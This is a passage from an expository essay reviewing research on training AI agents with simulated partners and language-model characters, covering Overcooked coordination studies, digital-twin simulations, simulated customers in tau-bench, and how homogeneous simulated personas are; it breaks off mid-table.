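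The experiment also compares two of the routes, copying a companion and training beside one. Carroll and colleagues tried using the imitation human, built from the same recordings, directly as the teammate. In simulation it generally did better than self-play agents but worse than the agent that had trained beside it. This may be partly because the imitation was crude. It got stuck so often that they added a rule to make it move at random.

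The agents were fragile even after practicing with an imitation human. *OvercookedV2* (2025) reports that when people played with them in the simplest kitchen and did something slightly unusual, such as leaving plates on several counters, the agents stood in corners or repeatedly picked up an onion and put it down.

### More varied partners

Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, replaced human recordings with a varied set of artificial partners, a method they call Fictitious Co-Play. They trained 32 self-play agents from different random starting points, so that each could settle on its own conventions, and kept an untrained, a half-trained and a fully trained version of each. A new agent then practised with all of them. These partners no longer learned, so the new agent had to do all the adapting.

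Strouse and colleagues trained an agent to play a cooking game with partners of varying skill, including untrained and half-trained ones. The agent and an unfamiliar partner that imitated human play made 10.6 deliveries per game. Removing the untrained and half-trained partners from training reduced this to 4.7, and reduced deliveries with a partner that acted at random from 8.6 to 1.0. Varying the partners' network design as well did not improve results. Training with more partners helped up to a point, with 8.4 deliveries after training with 4 partners, 10.6 with 32 and 10.8 with 128.

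The 114 people in their online study also scored higher with this agent than with agents trained through self-play or alongside a model that imitates humans, and they preferred it. This is evidence that a learner's companions don't need to resemble people closely, at least when the task is fixed and everyone has the same goal.

People often want different things. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives the example of a player who dislikes onions and cooks only tomato soup, even though using tomatoes in that kitchen takes many extra steps. Every partner in a Fictitious Co-Play population learns to maximise the same score, so none of them insists on tomatoes, and an agent trained with them spoils the human's soup. Thirty-two neighbours with different skills but identical wants would leave a learner similarly unprepared for people with other preferences.

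Liang and colleagues tried to create partners whose styles fall between those of existing partners. They trained a network to compress a recorded game into a short list of numbers that captures the player's style, and to reproduce the player's moves from that list. Drawing new lists produces new partners, some of which blend the styles of recorded players. Despite the paper's title, these "generative agents" are unrelated to Smallville's and produce moves, not language. The researchers had 80 people play one-minute games in two difficult kitchens, the second of which offers a choice of onion or tomato soup. The table gives the average team scores.

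| The agent's partners in training | Onion soup only | Onion or tomato |
|---|---|---|
| Fictitious Co-Play population | 26.2 | 34.4 |
| Partners generated from that population | 57.9 | 65.4 |
| Population trained to behave diversely | 76.2 | 64.0 |
| Partners generated from that diverse population | 81.1 | 88.3 |
| Imitation humans | 53.5 | 85.3 |
| Partners generated from human games | 59.7 | 77.5 |
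| Partners generated from the diverse population, adjusted toward human games | 91.1 | 93.1 |

Generated partners usually helped, sometimes a great deal. The best result in both kitchens came from using a few dozen recordings of real play to steer a model built mostly from simulated play, though in the second kitchen its lead over plain imitation humans was too small to be statistically reliable. Generated partners cannot supply a skill that the original population lacks entirely. When Liang and colleagues tried a population in which no agent had learned to use tomatoes, neither the partners generated from it nor the agents trained with them ever used any.

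Practice with varied partners helps most if the learner can work out which kind it is facing. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) sorts partners into types and trains one agent to respond to each. During play, the agent keeps a weight for every type. After each move by the partner, it raises the weights of types that predicted the move and lowers the others, then gives a small equal share of the total weight back to every type. No type's weight falls to zero, so the agent can adapt when the partner changes strategy halfway through. In tests with 119 participants, the agent scored significantly higher than one trained by Liang and colleagues' method. Its weakness is that it can only treat a partner unlike any of the types as the nearest type it knows.

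This ability let the learner in the mixed town share with the sensitive neighbours. It would also let a learner raised among characters treat people as a separate type, but only if some of those characters had reacted the way people do.

### One partner in many kitchens

In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) challenged the view, suggested by the work above, that a learner needs many different companions. They went back to self-play, with a single partner, and varied the kitchen instead. Their agent trained for three billion steps on layouts from a program that can generate about 10^17 solvable ones. They kept the five standard kitchens out of its training.

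Eighty people then played in two of the standard kitchens, 40 in each. The many-kitchens agent scored significantly higher than a Fictitious Co-Play agent, even though the latter had trained in the same kitchen it was tested in. Fictitious Co-Play scored zero when partnered with other agents in 100 newly generated kitchens.

This seems to be because an agent confined to one kitchen can learn a fixed sequence, such as going to the third square from the left and pressing the button, which fails as soon as the kitchen changes or someone stands in the way. The agent that never saw the same kitchen twice had to learn how soup gets made. It also seems to have learned to keep out of people's way, since it had the fewest collisions with them. Participants rated it the most adaptable and least frustrating partner.

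However, a method called E3T scored highest with people. It also uses self-play, but it mixes random moves into the partner's behaviour, which is a very easy way to add some variety.

A newer experiment limits the claim further. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) used a game in which two agents must meet at one of two goals. An agent trained with one partner and many goal positions coped well when the goals moved, but its score dropped when the partner was new. When both were new, it scored about half as much as an agent trained with varied partners and positions. A convention such as "meet at the goal on the left" works wherever the goals are, so moving them probably doesn't discourage it.

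Zhang and colleagues also tested the combination in Overcooked. They trained six partners across many kitchens, kept early, middle and late versions of each, and trained a new agent with all of them. When paired with 73 people in two kitchens, the new agent outscored every other agent they tried, including the many-kitchens agent, and participants rated it the most adaptable. They did not include E3T in this comparison. Some of the gain comes from also training the agent to predict what would happen next. Without that training, its scores with unfamiliar agents were clearly lower.

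An agent can therefore learn to make soup with strangers without training with varied partners, which is surprising given the earlier work. Training in many settings removes habits that depend on a particular place, but not habits that work everywhere with the same partner, such as taking in the sharing example. If every character shows distress 10% of the time, taking is still worth 1.5 each time when the scene moves from the bakery to a school or a farm. A developer with a limited budget could reasonably spend some of it on new settings, but not as a substitute for neighbours who react differently.

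### Partners with human reflexes

Partners can also differ in their physical limits. In *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control*, Simmons, De Ath and Everson (2026) split the controls of Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft gently, so that the learner fires the main engine and its partner fires the side thrusters.

Each of the 45 partners has its own limits, drawn from research on human performance. A partner takes on average 80 to 110 milliseconds to process what it sees and another 60 to 80 to press a key, then needs a short recovery before its next action. It also misses changes in speed and tilt that are too small for a person to notice. Within these limits, it learns to play as well as it can.

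In a pilot with 20 people playing alone, the limited partners played more like the people than unlimited agents did. On a statistic where zero means identical play, the difference from the people was 4.12 for the limited partners and 7.41 for the unlimited agents. Two random halves of the human group differed by 1.19, so the resemblance is still loose. The limited partners also varied much less than people in how long they held down the main engine.

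Learners that had trained with limited partners averaged 203 points with new partners of that kind and 267 with partners produced by three other methods. Fictitious Co-Play learners dropped from 280 with their own kind of partner to 233 with the others. Limited partners were the hardest to work with for every learner, so switching to other partners was bound to raise scores. The contrast is therefore weak evidence that training with limited partners makes learners more robust. When Simmons and colleagues compared the two sorts of learner on identical partners that neither had trained with, they found no reliable difference.

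A study with 100 people is planned, but the learners have not yet been tested with human partners. In a simulated town, the equivalent of human partners would be neighbours who get distracted, mishear things and answer late.

### Language models as stand-in teammates

None of the partners described so far used a language model. In *LLMs as Policy-Agnostic Teammates*, Justus and Baber (2025) asked whether language models could stand in for human teammates in a stag hunt, a standard game about trust. Two hunters each choose a target on a small grid. If both go for the stag, each gets 5 points. A hare is worth 1 point whatever the other hunter does, and a hunter who goes for the stag alone gets nothing.

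The best choice depends on how likely the companion is to go for the stag. If that probability is $q$, the stag is worth $5q$ on average and the hare is worth 1, so the stag is better when $q$ is above 20%, ignoring distances on the grid. A learner trained with stand-in partners would learn the wrong choice for people if $q$ were above 20% for one group and below it for the other.

Justus and Baber first gave three models, all since superseded, 15 arrangements of the grid, describing in words how far each hunter was from the stag and the nearest hare. They compared the models' answers with those of two expert judges and 30 ordinary participants from an earlier study. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement with the experts, the two larger models scored 0.60 and 0.58, while the participants scored 0.07, only slightly above chance. Justus and Baber count the models' result as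 a success, which it is if the aim is to simulate an expert, but the gap between the models and the participants is a reason for caution about using the models to simulate the people a learner is likely to meet.

Telling a model that it was risk averse or risk seeking shifted its choices, so a developer could create a group of hunters with different attitudes to risk by adding one sentence for each. In a final experiment, the models moved around the grid step by step beside a scripted hunter. Their paths looked broadly like those of ten human players, but the comparison relied on drawings of the paths and did not measure how similar they were.

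No learner trained with the models in any of the three experiments. Justus and Baber leave such training for future work, along with putting the models into teams with reinforcement learners.

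## What counts as humanlike behaviour, and how close the characters come

Two of the language models in the stag hunt matched the experts better than ordinary people did, so whether they count as humanlike depends on the comparison. Researchers use at least four standards:

- A character is *believable* if observers find its behaviour plausible for a person.
- A group of characters matches a *population* if its answers or choices have the same averages as those of real people.
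- A character matches an *individual* if it does what one particular person would do.
- A character matches people's *responses* if it reacts to what somebody else does in the way that people react to it.

A character can match a population, an individual or people's responses. All three are forms of fidelity because they depend on what real people do, whereas believability depends only on what observers expect.

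### Why a learner needs the right responses

In the earlier example, a learner dividing something with a neighbour gained 2 points for taking more than a fair share and lost 5 for seeing distress. If people are sometimes upset for reasons of their own, they might show distress after 10% of fair splits and 60% of unfair ones. The table compares them with characters who show distress 35% of the time whatever the learner does. These numbers, like the earlier ones, are invented.

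| | Distress after a fair split | Distress after an unfair split | Average reward for splitting fairly | Average reward for taking more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 10% | 60% | −0.5 | −1.0 |
| Characters | 35% | 35% | −1.75 | 0.25 |

If half of all splits are fair, people show distress 35% of the time overall, which is exactly the rate the characters show whether or not a split is fair. Nobody watching a single exchange would notice anything odd, because real people shrug off 40% of unfair splits and get upset after some fair ones. But a learner among these characters will take more than its share, because doing so doesn't make them any more likely to show distress.

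A learner therefore needs characters that respond as people do, at least in the reactions the learner's instincts detect. The characters do not have to copy particular people; Ruth the baker, for example, is not based on a real person. Studies of individuals are still useful because they test whether a language model given a description of a person does what that person would do. Developers rely on descriptions working this way whenever they write a persona.

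### Believability in Smallville

Park and colleagues tested believability by interviewing Smallville's residents after two game days. The questions covered what the residents knew about themselves, what they remembered, what they planned, how they would react to events such as a burning breakfast, and what they had concluded about other people. A hundred online raters each watched a replay of one resident's life and had access to its memories, then ranked five answers to each question from most to least believable. Four came from versions of the character that ran on gpt-3.5-turbo with different kinds of memory, and a person wrote the fifth.

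The table gives the results on TrueSkill, a rating system for video-game players in which equal ratings mean an even contest.

| Who answered | Rating |
|---|---|
| The full character | 29.89 |
| The character without reflection | 26.88 |
| The character without reflection or planning | 25.64 |
| An online worker playing the resident | 22.95 |
| The character without any of its memories | 21.21 |

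All the differences were statistically reliable except the one between the worker and the character without memories, so the human answers did about as well as the worst version of the character.

This was a weak human baseline, and Park and colleagues say they meant it only as a check for basic competence. One worker answered for each resident after watching the same kind of replay, and four did so badly that others had to replace them. But the result still shows a problem with the standard, because if raters find a character's answer more believable than a person's, they are rewarding something other than resemblance to people, perhaps fluency or detail.

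The interviews also tested what residents said they would do, which is easier than doing it. In the town, some residents walked into shops after closing time or into a one-person bathroom that was already occupied. One confused her neighbour Adam Smith with the eighteenth-century economist and described him as the author of *Wealth of Nations*. Over the two days, the share of pairs of residents who knew each other rose from 17% to 74%. That might be plausible for a small town, but Park and colleagues had no real town to compare it with.

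### Matching a population

Language models now predict fairly well how a population will answer a survey. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) measures the error as a total variation distance, the share of respondents who would have to change their answers for the simulated results to match the real ones. On new questions, the error was 3.7% for Claude Opus 5 and 3.3% for the newer Opus 5.5.

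The same two models were less impressive at predicting which way groups differ. Opus 5 got the direction right 82.9% of the time and Opus 5.5 80.9%. Predicting no difference earns 50%, and a simple statistical model using only demographic facts scored 76.8%.

Surveys mostly record what people think, but *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) also covers what people do. It turns 15 published studies into 30 tests. In one of the original studies, people disclosed more sensitive information when they could control which of their answers would be published, contrary to what one might expect. Li and colleagues gave twelve models from four families the situations from these studies and scored how well they reproduced the human results. Every model averaged between 50 and 64 out of 100, and newer or larger models were not reliably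 better.

The scale makes the 11 behavioural tests hard to interpret, though. Their score depends on a ratio $r$, which compares how often simulated people do something under one condition with how often they do it under another. When $r$ is between 1 and 100, the score is

$$50 + 50\,\frac{\ln r}{\ln 100}.$$

If the condition makes no difference, $r$ is 1 and the simulation still scores 50. If 70% of simulated people disclose something on a casual website and 50% on a formal one, $r$ is 1.4 and the score is about 54. Li and colleagues report that some setups scored above 95, but a score that high requires $r$ to exceed 63. The formula does not account for the size of the effect in real people, so characters that overreact score higher.

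### Simulations of real individuals

*Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) is the most thorough attempt to build "digital twins", or simulations of named individuals. An AI interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each on their lives and views. To simulate one of them, the program prompts the model with that person's whole transcript and an instruction to answer as that person.

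Participants also filled in questionnaires twice, two weeks apart, which showed how consistent their answers were. On 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, they repeated their answers 81% of the time. Simulations running on GPT-4o, which has since been superseded, matched the participants' answers 69% of the time. Dividing 69 by 81 gives the study's best-known figure, 85%.

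That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because random guessing gets about 35% of the answers right, which becomes 43% after the same division. Simulations given only a few demographic facts scored 71%, so the two-hour interview added 14 points.

In a 2026 revision, Park and colleagues repeated the work with Claude Opus 5.5 and compared several generations of OpenAI models on 50 of the participants, using the same prompt. Accuracy rose five points from GPT-4o to GPT-6.1 Sol, which matched Opus 5.5 at 70%. These 50 people repeated their own answers 80% of the time. Newer models are better at this, but the gain is modest for two model generations.

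The revision also addresses a criticism of digital twins by Peng and colleagues, who had found that simulations of individuals capture little that is particular to each person. Park and colleagues found the same for simulations built from demographic facts, which agreed with the real person 61% of the time and with a generic simulation, given no information about anyone, 75% of the time. When the model was given both the interview and the person's other survey answers, it agreed with the person 73% of the time and with the generic simulation 64% of the time.

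Another comparison is more worrying for a simulated town. Park and colleagues built simulations from a paragraph that each participant wrote about themselves, which is roughly how a Smallville resident begins. These simulations agreed with a stereotype, predicted from age, gender, race and politics, about 16 percentage points more often than with the person. Simulations built from the interview and survey answers agreed more often with the person, but only by about 4 points.

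### Where the simulated individuals fail

The weakest results came from five economic games played for real money. In the dictator game, a player decides how much of a sum to give to somebody else. The other games involve trusting a partner, repaying trust, paying into a shared pot, and cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma. These games are probably the most relevant part of the study for a learner, because each choice affects another person.

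Park and colleagues put every choice on a scale from 0 to 1 and measured the average error. Guessing at random gave an error of 0.39, and predicting the group's average for everyone gave 0.28. When people repeated the games two weeks later, their choices differed from their first ones by an average of 0.21. The Opus 5.5 simulations had errors between 0.27 and 0.29, so they were about as accurate as predicting the group's average, and adding the interview didn't help.

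In the older GPT-4o simulations, the correlation between simulated and real choices within each game averaged 0.09, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. How generous a person's simulation was barely predicted whether that person was more generous than others.

The simulated players' choices were also too close to the one that earns the most money. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews capture what people say they value, but not how far they act on those values when incentives push against them. Training a smaller model, Qwen3.5-27B, on the participants' own responses reduced the error to 0.24, but that model gave the same answer for nearly every participant and contributed too much instead of too little.

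Five social-science experiments gave more encouraging results. Two of them tested how a person's apparent intentions affect blame and how fairness affects emotions, which a learner's neighbours should get right. With Opus 5.5 and the fullest descriptions, the simulated effects correlated at 0.92 with the real ones but were typically about five times too large. Part of this exaggeration arises because the measure divides each effect by the spread of answers, and simulated people's answers vary too little. The correlation also rests on only five experiments. The first version of the paper reported a correlation of 0.98 for GPT-4o, which fell to 0.68 after Park and colleagues fixed an error in their calculation.

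An exaggerated response may be harmless in the sharing example, because the learner still learns to share. But the learner would get little practice with people who are only slightly annoyed or who hide their annoyance.

### One agent, many customers

The best evidence on responses comes from τ-bench, a test for customer-service agents. A language model normally plays a customer who wants something from an airline or a shop, such as a refund. The agent has to find out what the customer wants, follow the company's rules and make the right changes in a database. A program checks the database at the end.

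Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, recruited 451 people to play the customer in 165 tasks, with three people on each task, and had 31 language models play the same customers. The agent was always GPT-5.2. Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *MIMESIS*, later made the same kind of comparison with newer simulated customers and GPT-5.5 as the agent.

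| Who played the customer | Agent | Agent's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| People | GPT-5.2 | 63.6% |
| The easiest simulated customers in Zhou and colleagues' study | GPT-5.2 | 77.8% |
| GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash | GPT-5.5 | 82.4–84.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, without training as a customer | GPT-5.5 | 48.7% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, without training as a customer | GPT-5.5 | 47.6% |

Phan and colleagues also report a 63.6% success rate for their GPT-5.5 agent with people. Since this figure is identical to the earlier one, they probably reused the earlier human conversations. If so, part of the gap between people and the frontier models comes from the better agent. Correcting for this would widen the gap for the Qwen models, because the stronger agent should have raised their figures too.

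Even within the earlier study, which used the same agent throughout, changing the customer made a difference of 14 points. Frontier models make easy customers because they cooperate and supply the facts the agent needs. The weak models are difficult customers, though not necessarily in the way people are. Zhou and colleagues tried four fine-tuned simulators that also lowered the agent's success rate below its rate with human customers, which they attributed to the simulators' trouble following a complicated role. Practising with a simulated customer who forgets what they came for is poor preparation for a customer who is impatient.

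A simulator could also arrive at the human success rate by accident, if it made easy tasks too hard and hard tasks too easy. Zhou and colleagues therefore sorted the tasks into five groups by difficulty and computed

$$\text{error}=\sum_{g=1}^{5}\frac{n_g}{N}\,\bigl|\hat p_{\text{sim}}(g)-\hat p_{\text{human}}(g)\bigr|,$$

where $n_g$ is the number of tasks in group $g$, $N$ is the total number of tasks, and the two $\hat p$ terms are the agent's success rates with simulated and real customers. When they compared groups of people with each other, the error was 0.081. For GPT-4o playing the customer, it was 0.096. Phan and colleagues' figures for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5 are much worse, at 0.188 and 0.208, although the change of agent may account for some of that. On this measure, there is no sign that newer frontier models make more realistic customers.

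Zhou and colleagues also scored the conversations themselves and combined everything into an index from 0 to 100. Groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other, and the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. A model's general ability did not reliably predict its score, except in the GPT series. In a small trial, the researchers rewrote the prompt for GPT-5-mini to correct the differences they had found. Some of the model's habits became more human, but its index score fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

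Training works better than prompting, at least in one case. MIMESIS-9B is a fine-tuned simulator that Phan and colleagues trained on millions of human conversations and then on 13 kinds of awkward behaviour, such as changing the requirements halfway through. Its error on task difficulty was 0.069, slightly lower than the figure for groups of people. On reactions to the agent's mistakes, it scored 92.5 out of 100, against 93.5 for people. But it scored only 52 on conversational style, where people scored 87, so it can be about as difficult as a person without sounding like one. (Part of its training took place in customer-support scenarios, which probably helped.)

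The comparison with people has limits. The "reactions to mistakes" score counts certain words and phrases in all of a customer's messages, including those that don't follow a mistake. The human customers were also playing a part, with no real refund at stake, and most were English speakers in the United States. *Lost in Simulation* (2026), a similar study with GPT-4o as the agent, recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. It calls simulated users unreliable proxies for real ones.

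A learner's neighbours would have to handle much more than refunds. Zhou and colleagues warn that their results may not extend to open-ended social interaction. There is no obvious equivalent of the database check for judging whether Ruth responded properly to an insult.

### Concordia's advice on validation

Vezhnevets and colleagues suggest ranking the evidence for a simulation the way medical researchers rank evidence for a treatment. The best evidence is that the simulation's predictions hold in real life, followed in order by controlled experiments, observational data and agreement with existing theory. The τ-bench studies are controlled experiments. Smallville's believability ratings don't really fit in this ranking, because nobody compared the residents' behaviour with anything people did.

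Vezhnevets and colleagues would accept less evidence for a simulation that helps researchers choose what to study next than for one that guides decisions with real consequences. Raising an AGI surely involves such decisions, so a developer would need the stronger evidence.

They recommend testing predictions on new human data that could not have influenced the model, and checking that harmless changes of wording don't alter the result. They warn that success on one question does not carry over to another, so good survey predictions are little reason to trust a character's reaction to an insult. Where researchers can't recruit the people they want to simulate, Vezhnevets and colleagues would accept weaker evidence.

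They list three problems they do not know how to solve. The first is contamination. A language model is trained on many papers about the prisoner's dilemma, so its moves may reflect the papers rather than what people do. Some researchers disguise the game by inventing a different story with the same incentives. Contamination might help explain why Park and colleagues' simulated players came too close to the most profitable choice, since textbooks present it as the rational one. It also makes the low scores on the privacy tests more striking, because the models' training data may well have included the studies they failed to reproduce.

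The second problem is that a model may reproduce stereotypes of a group instead of its members' experience, especially for minorities. The results for one-paragraph personas suggest this worry is justified. The third is how to validate a simulation of a specific individual. Park and colleagues questioned the same people again after two weeks, which is a good partial answer for real people but can't be done for invented ones like Ruth.

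### Are the characters good enough?

Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Simulating Society Requires Simulating Thought* that a simulated person needs an explicit structure of beliefs and causes as well as plausible behaviour, so that changing one belief changes whatever depends on it. Without that structure, they say, a model tends to rephrase its earlier opinion when circumstances change. They imagine a town meeting on flood insurance where simulated renters, planners and coastal residents all settle on the same subsidy and nobody mentions the fear of losing their home.

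One objection is that people are inconsistent too, and often invent their reasons afterwards. Li and colleagues reply that human contradictions, unlike a model's, come from a person's memories and values.

A learner encounters only what a neighbour says and does, so Ruth doesn't need beliefs in the required form if she reacts as a person would in every situation the learner creates. But a learner that is still exploring will create many situations that no developer thought to test. A character that merely imitates familiar reactions is most likely to go wrong in those situations, so Li and colleagues' concern about changed circumstances still applies.

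The best argument for using the characters is that many uses don't require them to match people closely. They predict population averages well, and in the experiments they usually got the direction of an effect right. The cooking-game research shows that an agent can learn to work with people by practising with partners that are not very humanlike. Despite their results, Zhou and colleagues recommend simulated users for fast, broad comparisons, as long as people then repeat a smaller set of the tasks.

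A learner could reasonably use today's characters to practise following a conversation and remembering who promised what, and to learn that neighbours have their own plans. There is much less reason to use them to teach it how much an action hurts or pleases somebody. Before relying on the characters for that, developers could show a few hundred of the learner's actions to both people and characters, and compare how often each group is hurt, pleased or indifferent. This would cost far less than raising the learner among people, and it would test the reactions that the learner's instincts depend on.

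## Whether the characters differ from one another as people do

A town could pass that comparison even if all 25 of its characters behaved alike. If every character takes offence as often as the average human, a learner has no reason to tell them apart, and it would later treat touchy and easygoing people the same way.

### Spread and coverage

Variety in a population can mean several things:

- *Spread between persons* is how much people differ from each other in what they usually do.
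- *Spread within a person* is how much one person's behaviour varies between occasions when the situation is the same.
- *Coverage* is the share of the human range, including its rare types, that has a character close to it.

Characters are *homogeneous* if they differ from one another less than real people do. For any behaviour $Y$ that can be put into numbers, the two kinds of spread add up to the total variance. With $i$ standing for the person,

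$$\operatorname{Var}(Y)=\operatorname{Var}_i\bigl(\mathbb{E}[Y\mid i]\bigr)+\mathbb{E}_i\bigl[\operatorname{Var}(Y\mid i)\bigr].$$

The first term is the spread between people, and the second is the average spread within a person. In the three invented towns below, a learner asks its neighbours for small loans, and $Y$ is 1 if a neighbour lends and 0 otherwise.

| Neighbours | Loans granted | Spread between persons | Spread within a person |
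|---|---|---|---|
| Half lend 90% of the time, half lend 10% | 50% | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| Everyone lends 50% of the time | 50% | 0 | 0.25 |
| Half always lend, half never do | 50% | 0.25 | 0 |

The average and the total variance are the same in all three towns, so a survey that asks each resident once cannot distinguish them. Living in them is quite different, though. Remembering who is generous helps in the first town and is pointless in the second, while in the third, one refusal means that person will never lend. If the loans vary in size, the total variance can also shrink. For example, if people lend anything from 0 to 60 dollars and average 30, a town where everybody always lends 30 has the right average but no variance.

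Even in a perfectly realistic population, a learner may meet rare types of people too rarely to learn much about them. In 1,000 encounters with random strangers, it would meet about 50 people of a type that makes up 5% of the population, but only about one of a type that makes up 0.1%. It would have a 37% chance (0.999 to the power of 1,000) of never meeting the rarer type.

A small town makes this worse because the learner keeps meeting the same neighbours. If developers picked 25 residents at random from the real population, 28% of such towns would have nobody of a type that makes up 5% of people, and about 97.5% would have nobody of a type that makes up 0.1%. Developers who want the learner to cope with rare types of people have to include them on purpose.

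### How similar the models' answers are

The best-known evidence of homogeneity comes from Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*. They gave more than 70 language models 100 open-ended requests taken from real chatbot use, had each model answer every request 50 times, and compared the embeddings of the answers. A similarity of 1 means that two embeddings point in the same direction. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two models from the same company wrote the same motto for a social media page.

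Answers to unrelated requests had a similarity of 0.1 to 0.2. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue that comparing against these answers makes the effect look larger than it is. Two answers to the same request share a topic and a format, so they will be fairly similar even if their ideas differ. When they selected pairs of the original answers that expressed different ideas, they found a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs exceeded 0.8, compared with 61% of all same-request pairs in the original study. The models do repeat themselves, but similarity above 0.8 is only two or three times as common as in that baseline.

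Neither study measured how much people repeat each other. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the answers involved a river. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so they might often give this answer too.

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) compared language models' answers with people's in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*. They recruited 3,200 Americans from 16 groups defined by race, gender, age or disability, and asked them open questions about immigration, healthcare or what life is like for someone like them. Four models, all since superseded, answered as members of the same groups, 100 times per question. On nearly every measure, the models' answers varied less than the people's. When Wang and colleagues sorted the answers into five categories,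 those from GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 tended to fall into only three.

Language models can flatten groups, portraying their members as more alike than they are. Models playing non-binary people often described the hardship of having their pronouns ignored, as though all non-binary people used the same pronouns. One human participant said they used both "he" and "they". Some simulated groups also sounded more like outsiders imitating the group than like its members. For example, GPT-4, playing a person with impaired vision, mentioned eyesight in an answer about immigration. A learner that met such characters would get a poor idea of the group and would not learn how its members differ.

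### Variety in what characters do

Varied wording is not much use to a learner if the neighbours all do the same thing. Ruth the baker can refuse a loan in a hundred different sentences, but the learner also needs some neighbours who haggle and some who lend and then complain about it.

Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, come closest to measuring this. They took 5,000 real conversations with a chatbot about coding and 5,000 about writing, extracted what each user wanted, and had 24 simulators pursue the same goals. Another model described how each user behaved, for example whether they revealed information gradually or how they reacted to a bad answer. The researchers then sorted the descriptions into 500 clusters and compared the share of real conversations in each cluster, $P(c)$, with the share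 of simulated ones, $Q(c)$. Their main measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

$$\mathrm{JS}=\tfrac12\sum_c P(c)\log\frac{P(c)}{M(c)}+\tfrac12\sum_c Q(c)\log\frac{Q(c)}{M(c)},\qquad M=\tfrac12(P+Q),$$

which is 0 when the shares are identical. It rises both when simulated users lack behaviours that real ones show and when they show behaviours that real ones lack. The models in the table have since been superseded.

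| Who played the users | Coding | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| Other real users with similar goals | 0.028 | 0.020 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.246 | 0.466 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.248 | 0.479 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.427 | 0.613 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, chosen at random for each conversation | 0.226 | 0.459 |
| UserLM-8b, trained on real users' messages | 0.349 | 0.411 |

When simulating coding users, Gemini 3.1 Pro was good at asking for alternatives and rejecting bad solutions. It largely failed to reproduce terse users who give orders, and it added greetings, farewells and gushing thanks that real users seldom use. When Mehri and colleagues compared the raw text instead of the descriptions, every simulator looked close to the real users because similar subject matter hid the differences in behaviour.

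These figures reflect both a lack of variety among the simulators and their unlikeness to people, so they do not measure homogeneity alone. The simulators also received a goal but no persona, whereas a resident of a simulated town has a history and a temperament. The table therefore shows how models behave by default, which is the starting point for any persona.

### Why the characters come out alike

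One language model usually plays all the characters. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, tested how much a short description makes one simulated person differ from another. They gave GPT-4o, since superseded, personas of six facts (race, sex, age, education, income and party) and asked each persona each survey question 50 times. For 57% of persona-question pairs, all 50 answers were identical.

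Real people mostly repeat their own survey answers, as the digital-twin study found, so it is not very alarming that the model repeats its answer for a single persona. But thousands of real people fit any such six-fact description, and they disagree with each other. The model gives all of them one answer, so two residents with similar short personas will probably behave like the same resident.

Much of the concentration comes from assistant training. Jang and colleagues asked models to choose among options in stated proportions, such as A 70% of the time and B 30%. In 200 separate requests, GPT-4o chose A every time. They then tested OLMo-2, whose developers published every training stage, and measured what share of its answers would have to change to match the requested proportions. The share was 24% after text prediction alone, 32% after training on examples of good replies, 41% after training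 on preferences between answers, and 44% after a final stage of reinforcement learning. The increase is not explained by more training alone. For Qwen2.5, the share was 20% after text prediction and 17% after much more training on ordinary text and code, but 54% in the assistant version.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) attributes this concentration to human raters, who prefer text that feels familiar. This can't be the whole explanation, since Jang and colleagues also found it in a Mistral model that, according to its developers, was trained on examples, without such ratings.

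Training on text prediction rewards a model for matching how often people give each answer. If 70% of people write A and 30% write B, a model that gives A a probability of 70% has an average prediction loss of 0.61, while one that gives A 99% has a loss of 1.39. This weakens Wang and colleagues' argument that the problem starts with text prediction because it rewards the most likely answer. Models trained this way still match the proportions imperfectly, as the 24% for OLMo-2 suggests, but later training caused much of the problem.

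Developers cannot fix this by raising the *temperature*, a setting that makes less likely words more probable. For some of the requested proportions, the odds in favour of the model's most likely answer were about $e^{14}$, or 1.2 million to one. A temperature of $T$ changes these odds to $e^{14/T}$. At 2, the highest temperature GPT-4o's interface allows, they are still about 1,100 to one, and a 70/30 split would need a temperature near 17. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4 was already producing nonsense at 1.4. At that temperature, its answers contained as many unusual word combinations as people's but were still less varied on the measures of meaning.

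Developers add to the problem when they have the same model write the personas. Paglieri, Cross and colleagues (2026) report in *Persona Generators* that simply asking a model for diverse personas usually produces ones that cluster around stereotypical responses.

### Better personas

Paglieri and colleagues tried to make the personas more varied by improving the program that writes them. They ran a search in which a language model repeatedly rewrote the program's code. After each change, the program produced 25 characters, who answered questionnaires in Concordia, and the search kept the versions whose characters' answers were most spread out. After 500 rounds, they compared 100 characters from the best version with 1,000 real people on a personality questionnaire that the search had not used.

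| How the personas were made | Share of the human range covered |
|---|---|
| A name and nothing else | 28.1% |
| Concordia's usual formative memories | 44.0% |
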